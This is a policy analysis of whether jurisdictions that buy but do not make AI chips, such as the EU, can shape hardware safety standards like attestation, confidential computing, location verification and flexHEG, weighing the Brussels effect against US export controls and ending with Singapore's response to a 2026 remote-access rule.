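# How far jurisdictions that do not make AI chips can shape their safety standards

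## AI chips, safety mechanisms and standards

AI chips are processors for training or running large AI models in data centres. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. A few firms in a few countries design and manufacture these chips. Most other countries buy them, and some buyers, most notably the European Union, also regulate how companies use them. Because advanced AI depends on this hardware, researchers and legislators have become interested in building safety and security features into it. Such features can keep data secret while the chip processes it, prove which software the chip is running, or show where the chip is. A hardware safety standard is a requirement or an agreed specification for such a feature, whether it is in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or the server around it.

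Experts disagree about how much influence the countries that buy AI chips can have over these standards. Some hold that a large market gives a country enough influence, because firms will build what its law demands. Others hold that the producing firms and their governments decide, and everyone else buys what they offer. A third view is that a country without an AI chip industry can still gain influence by supplying things the industry needs, such as machines, money or expertise. Judging between these views requires knowing something about who makes which part of an AI chip and what the proposed safety features do.

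### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia, AMD and Google, all American companies, design their own AI chips, including the security circuits, and control the firmware. Nvidia is by far the largest seller. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), an article from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, put Nvidia's estimated global market share as high as 84 percent.

These companies send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms, instead of running their own factories. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan, whose share of that segment Clingendael puts above 90 percent. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to pattern circuits onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Canon and Nikon of Japan compete in an older technology that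 prints coarser patterns.

The processor also needs fast memory close beside it. Three firms make this "high-bandwidth memory": SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the packaging, which joins processor and memory on a shared base. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no current alternative to TSMC's process at comparable scale or yield. Many chips then pass through server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and often through distributors and a diffuse network of resellers (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026).

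*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule for AI chips therefore need not affect phones, cars or ordinary computers.

Chip designers have more power to decide on safety features than other companies in the supply chain. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), each Nvidia H100 GPU leaves the factory with secret keys fused into it and checks on start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. A buyer therefore cannot add a safety feature to the firmware unless the designer writes or approves it. TSMC could seriously threaten to refuse to make a chip, as could ASML to refuse to sell a machine, but neither company writes the firmware.

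### Which countries count as producers

A producer jurisdiction hosts the design or leading-edge fabrication of AI chips at scale. A non-producer jurisdiction buys and regulates AI chips but hosts neither at scale. The United States qualifies as a producer on design alone. The European Union is a non-producer. It has its own chipmakers, and its Chips Act has helped consortia, often including TSMC, build plants such as the one in Dresden, but those plants do not make leading-edge AI processors.

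The Netherlands is harder to classify. It counts as a non-producer because it neither designs nor fabricates AI chips, but ASML makes the lithography machines that all leading-edge chips require, which gives the country leverage that other buyers lack. The United Kingdom is also a non-producer, although it is home to Arm, which licenses processor architectures around the world, and Graphcore, whose AI chips never took a large share of the market.

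Taiwan is a producer because of TSMC, even though TSMC mostly makes chips designed by American firms. South Korea is harder to classify. Its memory chips are an input, like ASML's machines, but Samsung also makes advanced logic chips. Whether it does so at scale, compared with TSMC, is a matter of judgement.

China both makes AI chips and buys them. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and the Chinese foundry SMIC fabricates it. Clingendael mentions claims that SMIC has already made 5-nanometre-class circuits, which would cast doubt on the assumption that such work needs the latest Western machines. China meets the definition of a producer on design alone. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia took $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026. Because China has a domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips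 and the EU does not, a concession that China wins from Nvidia is weak evidence of what the EU could win.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs, which others can check. Most of the other mechanisms build on it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's GPUs, sets out the steps:

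1. Each GPU carries a unique secret key, fused into the hardware, and a certificate that identifies the device as a genuine Nvidia product.
2. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (short digital fingerprints of the code) and derives from the mixture a second pair of keys, for signing reports. Different firmware gives different signing keys.
3. A verifier, which is a program on the user's side, checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate.
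4. The verifier fetches a report from the GPU, checks the signature, and checks the fingerprints of the firmware and driver in it.
5. If everything matches, the user can release the GPU for confidential work.

The root of that chain belongs to Nvidia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that such schemes rest on trust in the vendor's keys and do not show where the machine physically is. A European authority that relied on attestation would depend on an American company's certificates. Attestation is in commercial use. Ansari considers new applications possible in the near term with engineering but no fundamental research, but says a version that could resist a hostile state with physical access to the chip still requires research and development.

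Confidential computing uses attestation to protect data while a chip is processing it. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and in transit, but the processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, which the machine's operator can read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a setup in which the customer's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts with keys that the host system never holds. The GPU starts in a confidential state and releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified. Traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and among GPUs, is then encrypted.

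On Nvidia's earlier H100, from the Hopper generation, neither the GPU's memory nor the direct links between GPUs had this protection, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) noted. For larger jobs, Nvidia's solution was to assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treat the links inside the group as private. With the newer Blackwell generation, an operator can divide a server into confidential sets of one, two, four or eight GPUs that share the same links, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). This makes part of Ansari's April 2026 assessment out of date, because it still gave the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation.

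The usual objection used to be that protection slowed computation. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Running a finished model (inference) lost about 1 to 3 percent of throughput when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40 percent with some stock configurations. Training on all eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 percent, because the GPUs must encrypt everything they exchange. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an evident interest in a low figure, although they report that Nvidia's own measurements agree for inference. They assumed the security guarantee held without testing it, and they measured no traffic between servers. The mechanism looks mature for models in everyday use, but these measurements do not show whether it is ready for training runs across thousands of GPUs in many servers.

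### Location verification

A chip that can sign messages can also help to show where it is. The method in most proposals measures delay. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

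maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Frankfurt gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and come back, so the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Singapore, roughly 10,000 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 67 milliseconds. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would lower the maximum distance to 1,000 kilometres, but only if the signal went by fibre all the way.

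A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, since congestion or a roundabout route can delay the reply from a chip in the next building. A reply that takes 80 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 12,000 kilometres. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume the worst when a reply is slow. Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle, so using several landmarks narrows the area to where the circles overlap. The method is still imprecise, and O'Gara and colleagues consider supplementing it with satellite signals for chips close to a border.

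*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of this kind of tracking as high, on a timescale of two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) place it among the measures that governments could implement in about one year, citing a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and Nvidia's own work. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, and the company now requires certain cloud providers outside the United States to use it. The service relies on an open-source program that the customer installs (NVIDIA, 2026), and it estimates chips' locations from equipment data and network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service offers cryptographic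 attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on Hopper.

Cost is a minor obstacle for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald put it at under $1 million for firmware development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. Ansari, drawing on the same 2024 study, gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. The method works only once a chip is installed and online, so it misses diversion during shipping. A determined owner might also distort the timing, compromise a landmark server or tamper with the chip. Ansari therefore rates software-based versions as near-term and tamper-resistant hardware versions as still a matter for research.

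### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. It could then sign statements about the chip's work, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of computing operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model.

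The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. Its firmware might halt a large training run that lacked a required safety test, or block the chip altogether if the owner missed a regular update, say every three months. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and, optionally, destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The design deliberately leaves open who sets the rules. It could be the chip's owner alone, a quorum of states, or something in between. This is the most interesting part of the design for countries that make no chips, because it could give them a vote over hardware they did not build. To earn their trust, the design would have to be open source and open to audit, and all parties would need a way to monitor the manufacture of the enclosures and guarantee processors. Otherwise a buyer would have to trust the enclosure's maker instead of the chip designer.

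FlexHEG is still mainly a design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that set out the idea, expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still classed it as plausible technology without working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Metering computation on the chip itself, a related idea, is estimated to need 18 months to four years of development by leading firms, and then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. A government that wants such hardware in the early 2030s would have to start now.

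### Protecting the owner and constraining the owner

Some of these features are owner-protecting, meaning they secure the chip for whoever owns it. Confidential computing is the main example, although a cloud company that owns the chips typically turns it on for customers who want protection from the cloud company itself. Other features are owner-constraining, meaning they let an outside party check the owner, as location verification does, or restrict the owner, as offline licensing does. Under offline licensing, the chip performs a set amount of work and then slows down or stops until its owner obtains a new cryptographic licence.

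Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's monitoring software cannot disable a GPU or alter its behaviour, and that the company limited it this way to head off fears of a remote off-switch.

Governments of countries that buy AI chips have reason to want owner-protecting features, because their hospitals, ministries and companies process sensitive data on hardware they often do not control, sometimes in foreign-owned data centres. Sellers benefit too, because protected chips attract customers who handle confidential information. Demand for the protection of models and data has already led Nvidia to develop confidential computing, so the interests of regulators and producers mostly align on these features.

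Whether a feature that constrains a chip's owner is useful or a liability depends on who the outside party is. If it is the buyer's own regulator, the feature could supply evidence that the regulator now lacks. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari observes that the Union has no independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. If the outside party is a foreign government, the same feature becomes a liability. Ansari considers the objection to remote disabling more political than technical, because whoever can disable the chips gains leverage that many states will find unacceptable.

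O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location reports could make Washington less likely to extend its export controls to more countries, since it would have less reason to fear that chips pass through them to China. A non-producer might then accept a constraint it dislikes in exchange for keeping its supply. That would be sensible, but it would hardly show that the country had shaped the standard.

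### Four forms of standard

The word "standard" covers at least four different things, and a country's chances differ among them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would make location verification mandatory for advanced AI chips that leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In December, Eastland reports, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The bill requires techniques that are feasible and appropriate at the time of enactment, but does not specify which to use. Any legislature can pass such a requirement for its own market, but this does not guarantee that anyone will build a product that meets it.

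A technical standard that supports a law fills in the law's details. In the European system, the law states what a product must achieve, and a standards body writes down how. A manufacturer who follows the standard can presume that the product complies with the law. Companies send many of the engineers who write these standards, so influence over them depends on expertise as well as votes.

In a certification scheme, independent laboratories test a product against fixed criteria and an authority issues a certificate. FIPS 140-3, an American standard for cryptographic hardware, works this way, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a similar scheme for the guarantee processor. Even a legally voluntary certificate can be unavoidable in practice if large buyers insist on it. A jurisdiction with good laboratories can use certification to influence safety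 standards without having a chip industry.

Industry specifications are agreements among companies. For example, the encrypted session between a server and an Nvidia GPU follows the Security Protocol and Data Model. Governments have no formal vote on these specifications, but much of what later becomes law or certification begins in them, because legislators prefer to require things that already work.

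### Degrees of influence

Influence over a chip also comes in degrees, from a veto at home to a change in the product that everyone buys:

1. **Blocking a feature.** The buyer's government bans chips that contain it, or forbids its use. This takes no engineering, but it succeeds only if the producer may and will sell the chip without the feature. If the Chip Security Act became law, a country that refused location verification might have to go without American AI chips.
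2. **Switching on what exists.** The buyer demands that operators use a feature already in the chip, such as confidential computing. The producer has to do little or nothing.
3. **Obtaining a local version.** The producer supplies different firmware, or a different chip, for one market. Nvidia's H20 for China shows that the company will make such versions, though in that case the specification followed from American export rules and not from anything that China asked for.
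4. **Changing the chip sold worldwide.** The producer builds the feature into its standard product, so that buyers in countries with no such rule receive it as well.

How hard it is to reach a given degree of influence depends a good deal on whether the safety feature is in firmware or hardware. Firmware for delay-based location checks costs little, and once it exists the producer can send it to every customer. A flexHEG enclosure requires new hardware, years of lead time and perhaps a slower chip, which a producer would accept only if it wanted the buyer's business very much.

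If Nvidia ships a feature worldwide after the EU has asked for it, that belongs in the fourth degree only if Nvidia would not have shipped it anyway. This will often be hard to show for owner-protecting features, because customers already pay for them. Owner-constraining features are a clearer test, because few owners ask for them.

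## The case that a large market can set the standard

The idea that a buyer can set standards for goods it does not make owes most to Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) named a pattern she saw in privacy, competition, health and environmental law, in which the European Union writes a strict rule for its own market and companies then follow it in countries that never adopted it.

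Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the argument, describes two stages. In the first, the de facto Brussels effect, an exporter changes its product to keep its European customers, then sells that version everywhere because making one version is cheaper than making two. In the second, the de jure Brussels effect, the exporter persuades its own government to adopt the same rule, so that local competitors who do not export bear the same cost. The second stage often never happens. American privacy and food safety law, for example, stayed different from Europe's while much of global business followed the European rules.

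The EU does not have to persuade or threaten anyone for this to work, and it does not need an industry of its own. Bradford's examples include Google, Microsoft, General Electric and Intel, all American. Intel makes chips, but the EU fined it for its conduct in the market, not for anything in its processors. If the same mechanism worked for AI chips, the EU could require, say, that every AI chip sold in the Union support attestation that a European authority can check without relying on Nvidia's certificates. Nvidia would redesign its chips for Europe and then sell the new design to everyone to avoid making two kinds.

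### The five conditions

Bradford does not claim that this always happens. She gives five conditions, and all of them have to hold.

The first is market size, which she measures against the exporter's other sales. A producer that earns half its income in Europe will put up with a lot of regulation, but one that sells little there, or could easily sell the same goods elsewhere, may leave. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold many, adapted. Cloud companies and AI developers buy the AI chips, so the number of European consumers matters only indirectly. Europe's influence depends on how many chips go into European data centres and whether the producer could find other buyers for them. If chips are scarce, the producer could sell them elsewhere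 and would lose little by leaving Europe.

A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning experts who can write the rules and the power to punish companies or exclude them from its market. Bradford finds that the EU has the most capacity in trade and competition and the least in foreign and security policy, where member states have kept most of their authority. A chip rule could fall into either group. Confidential computing can be treated as data protection, but location verification mainly serves export control, which is much closer to security policy. The EU would also need engineers who can tell whether an attestation chain does what its maker claims.

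Third, the rules have to be stricter than anyone else's, because a product that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones too. Bradford attributes the EU's strictness to an aversion to risk and to the precautionary principle, which lets it act before anyone has quantified a danger. She concedes that a stricter country can take the EU's place, and cites the corporate governance law that the United States passed after the Enron scandal. If two jurisdictions are strict about different things, companies that cannot make a different product for each market may end up meeting both sets of demands. That could happen with chips if the United States insisted on location verification and the EU on confidentiality. But no chip could comply with both if the United States required it to report its location and the EU banned it from doing so.

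The fourth condition is that whatever the rule regulates cannot move away. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the rules are, but capital can leave, so a European tax on financial transactions might push trading to other financial centres. AI chips look more like capital. A developer that dislikes the rules for chips in Frankfurt can train its model in Texas and offer it to Europeans over the internet. The EU could close this gap by attaching the rule to the service instead of the data centre, for example by requiring that any model sold to Europeans run on chips with confidential computing. But European officials would then have to verify hardware on other continents, which is possible only if attestation already works well.

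Finally, the product has to be hard to split by market, or "non-divisible" in Bradford's term. Sometimes the reason is legal. A merger cannot go ahead in one country and not in another, so when the EU blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it. The reason can also be technical, as when Google struggled to separate its European data collection from the rest. Most often it is economic. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the products. Where a product is easy to split, companies follow the European rule only in Europe. Bradford gives the example of DVDs, whose region codes let film distributors set different prices and release dates in different parts of the world.

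An AI chip's circuits come from one expensive design, which favours making a single version, but its firmware can differ between customers, much as region codes do. Nvidia could also build a feature into every chip and switch it on only in Europe, in which case other markets would get the hardware without the safety standard.

Bradford observes that market size and divisibility are largely outside a government's control, while the other three conditions reflect political choices. The EU could therefore hire chip engineers, pass strict rules and aim them at services that cannot move elsewhere, and still fail because its market was too small or because companies could cheaply make a separate version for it.

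### Adapting the theory to AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act when it was still a draft. It kept the five conditions in outline but changed them in ways that matter for chips.

If complying with European rules makes a product more expensive or worse, and customers outside Europe would switch to another product, the company has a reason to sell them a non-compliant version. If those customers see European compliance as a sign of quality, the company has a reason to sell them the compliant one. Chips sold outside Europe would therefore be more likely to include features that protect the owner, which buyers everywhere want, than features that constrain the owner.

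The other change is a closer look at the cost of making two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that this cost is high when "early forking" is needed, meaning that a developer must change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two lines of technology. A flexHEG enclosure would be an early fork, while a firmware update for location checks would be a late one.

They expected a de facto effect for some of the AI systems that the draft classed as high-risk, a group estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They thought the most likely cases were medical devices, some systems for managing workers, certain legal software and some biometric categorisation systems. The requirements they thought most likely to spread outside the EU were those for risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They thought an effect was less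 likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. They also thought foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products build) might be affected, although the draft did not yet class them as high-risk.

### What companies have done since

Most of these predictions remain untested. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the EU adopted an amending law. The law firm Burges Salmon says this law changed the Act's timetable but not its structure. Most obligations will now apply only in 2027 and 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Artificial intelligence*.

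There is more evidence for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added duties for them, which took effect in August 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) had predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU market and generally comply with the Act even in the United States. They have stayed, and *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice. More than 100 companies have signed a separate voluntary pledge, the AI Pact, according to BDO's *EU AI Act*.

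It is less clear whether they comply. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the European Commission has questioned whether leading developers disclose enough about their training data. Even full compliance with a European code would not show that a company had changed what it sells in the United States. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article otherwise favourable to the Act, notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services. Bradford's fifth condition predicts this when a product is easy to split.

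The most systematic evidence on companies comes from a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of how firms around the world refer to the AI Act. The underlying data appear in *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the foundation and UNESCO, and cover 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, picked mostly large firms within each, aimed for about 60 percent from developed markets, and let investors nominate additions. A language model read each company's public reports, policies and web pages and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

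Only 13 percent of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (The report also gives 28.7 percent in one place, but its sector figures fit the lower number.) Of those companies, 53 percent cited the AI Act and 12 percent cited the voluntary framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Hajdari reports that 47 percent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. Of these non-EU companies, just under 40 percent were North American, about 28 percent were Asian, and about 24 percent were from European countries outside the Union. Nearly 40 percent were information technology companies.

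About 205 companies in the sample cited the Act, so the 47 percent based outside the EU amount to fewer than 100, or roughly 4 percent of all non-EU companies in the sample. The rate is much higher among American IT firms, as Bradford's theory would predict, with one in five of those in the dataset citing the Act.

The data do not establish the opening claim in Hajdari's article that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, so a company in California may cite the Act because it is legally bound by it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this extraterritorial reach from voluntary adoption. The distinction matters because a company can follow the Act for its European customers without applying the same standards elsewhere.

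Citing a law also takes far less effort than redesigning a chip. A citation is a sentence in an annual report, whereas a redesign takes years of engineering and commits the producer to the result. The same dataset shows that companies do not always put what they write into practice. Only 12.4 percent had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. Testing for the de facto effect would also require knowing whether a company applies the Act's requirements everywhere or only in Europe, which the disclosures do not reveal. The study is decent evidence that the AI Act has become the best-known reference point for AI governance, but it offers very little evidence about whether a producer would change hardware.

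### What legislatures have done since

Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways the AI Act might lead other countries to pass similar laws. Governments might see it as a good blueprint, the EU might promote it in international bodies, adoption might be cheaper because companies already comply, or the EU might reward adoption through trade rules. They expected mainly the EU's close trading partners to copy the Act, and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States.

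So far, other countries have copied the Act less than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru, whose AI laws resemble the EU's but have weak oversight, and finds only two other countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks. Privacy Laws & Business adds Chile. China has written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative models. The United States has no general federal AI law.

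If Brazil, Canada and other countries copied a European chip rule, it would cover a larger market, which could matter even if the United States never adopted it. In Bradford's account, copying happens when exporters lobby their home government to adopt the foreign rule they already follow. That mechanism looks weaker for chips because it depends on exporters having local competitors that do not export, and Nvidia seems to have few of those.

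### Objections and replies

The policy analyst Alex Engler accepted much of Bradford's theory but expected the AI Act to have a limited effect. His 2022 analysis, Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, examines the draft by type of product. Machinery and medical devices with built-in AI are made on production lines, and a second line is expensive, so he expected manufacturers to adapt their products worldwide. Software is more flexible, but LinkedIn would still find it hard to run its job recommendations under different rules in different places, because its users form one international network. A firm that builds separate résumé-screening models for each client could follow the Act in Europe and skip the costly parts, such as human oversight, elsewhere.

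Applied to AI chips, this distinction supports Bradford's case as much as it weakens it. A chip's circuits are mass-produced from a fixed design and are hard to vary by market, while its firmware is code that is easy to vary. Engler's argument therefore suggests that the EU has a better chance of spreading features that need new circuits, if the producer agrees to build them at all, than features that need only firmware.

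He also doubted that the EU would write the detailed rules alone, even where they did spread, because the European standards bodies that fill in the Act's details work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments take part in both. This objection seems stronger for chips than for most products, because even if the EU succeeded in demanding a standard for attestation, Nvidia's engineers might draft most of it.

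Almada and Radu (2024) argue in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that a Brussels effect is likely despite such doubts, but they do not welcome it. The Act borrows its method from product safety law, which in their view protects fundamental rights poorly, and other countries would copy this weakness too. A rule for chips would avoid part of this problem, since laboratories can test encryption more easily than respect for human dignity. They also worry that when legal requirements are abstract, the companies that must obey them largely decide what they mean, and this concern applies fully to a rule for chips.

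Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, questions the idea that one regulator exports its rules to the rest. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes several governments facing the same problem, with none sure what works and none in charge. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. Crum argues that AI fits this theory better than data protection did because its risks are far more uncertain, companies may welcome regulation as a way to gain customers' trust, and a few giants need not dominate the market. He adds that many of the Act's provisions are procedural and open-ended, which suits an approach based on learning from others.

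His first two reasons apply reasonably well to chips. Nobody yet knows which hardware-enabled mechanisms would survive a determined attacker, and customers already pay for confidential computing. The third does not apply, because a single company sells most AI chips. That concentration simplifies Bradford's mechanism, since only one or two firms would have to change their designs, but it also gives those firms more power to refuse.

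Bradford's defenders can answer that mutual learning explains why laws become similar but not why a company would change its product. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, and they can work together. If several buying countries learned from one another and adopted the same chip requirement, a producer would face that requirement across a larger market. Crum's assessment is also a forecast, made before most of the Act applied.

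Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect relies passively on the pull of the EU's single market, whereas the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls. Many other countries also want their own AI systems, which makes them less inclined to adopt someone else's rules.

### What would have to be true for chips

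None of these authors was writing about AI chips, so their disagreement cannot settle the matter. For a large market to set the safety standard for chips, the following would have to be true:

- Europe takes a large enough share of the producers' AI chips, and the producers could not sell those chips elsewhere on similar terms.
- Making a separate European version, or switching a feature on only in Europe, costs more than supplying one version to everyone.
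- EU law can reach the chip or the services that run on it, and European bodies have the expertise to test what a producer delivers.
- European governments want stricter rules than Washington does, and a single chip can meet both sets of demands.
- AI developers cannot escape the rule by moving their computing out of Europe.

A sixth premise is that producers are free to sell to the large market and to alter their products as they like. Bradford could mostly take this for granted. She argues that foreign governments can do little to stop European rules from spreading, but the exporters in her examples generally had both freedoms. AI chips are subject to American export controls, so a producer may need its own government's permission to do either.

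## The case that producers and their governments set the standard

A company in a non-producer country that wants an AI chip needs the designer to agree to sell it and, for some customers and destinations, the designer's government to license the sale. Either can attach conditions. According to this view, a country without chip designers can write its own rules, but its companies will still be buying the chips that Nvidia offers on terms that the US government allows.

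Nvidia controls its chips' circuits and firmware, so it can add a feature for every customer, or stop supplying a customer who refuses to use one. American export law covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that such a chip stays under that law after someone builds it into a foreign-made server. A GPU that TSMC made in Taiwan is therefore still subject to American rules in a Frankfurt data centre. A European buyer would gain little by switching supplier, since AMD and Google are American too.

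If the argument is right, new conditions should come from the United States, serve American aims and take effect abroad with little bargaining over their content. Three developments in late 2026 provide a test: a Commerce Department rule, an announcement by Nvidia and a bill close to passing Congress.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, American controls mainly covered where chips went. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best GPUs could often rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

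The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS counts computing in units of "total processing performance", which combine a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and sets the threshold at 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those GPUs:

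12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is a small number for a modern data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. That rule was never enforced, and BIS has rescinded it.

The obligations continue after delivery. If a foreign data centre starts selling computing above the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs authorisation even if it had no part in importing them. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them.

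Exporters also have to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre does not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre in Paris that has never served a Chinese company may therefore have to explain its customer checks to an American supplier, under a rule that no European legislature voted on.

The rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their use, when they go to five countries that BIS considers likely transit points for smuggling (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

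The rule also applies when a country designs its own chip and has TSMC make it. Foundries and packaging firms need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight explain that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries, notably Israeli firms, cannot be authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Most EU members are in the favoured groups, so a European designer is better placed, but American officials decide which countries are in those groups.

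The rule shows that the United States can impose conditions on data centres far from its territory. It is weaker evidence about hardware safety standards, because its conditions cover paperwork, customers and licences and do not require any feature in a chip. But it gives operators a reason to want reliable proof of where their chips are and who is using them, and attestation and location verification could provide some of it.

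The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule, and a foreign operator might benefit from a successful challenge in an American court.

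### How Singapore responded

Singapore is a useful test because it is rich, well governed and dependent on imported AI chips. On 17 November, a day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use the chips. He also repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, according to the Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed on site in Singapore in June 2025, when American and Singaporean authorities were investigating the cloud company over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

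The digital minister, Josephine Teo, then spoke to the American official in charge of BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* describes an agreement to work on "trusted access" for users in Singapore, and Teo welcomed BIS's plan to brief companies on the requirements. The public accounts of these talks cover how Singaporean companies can keep getting chips and do not mention any Singaporean proposal for how the checks should work.

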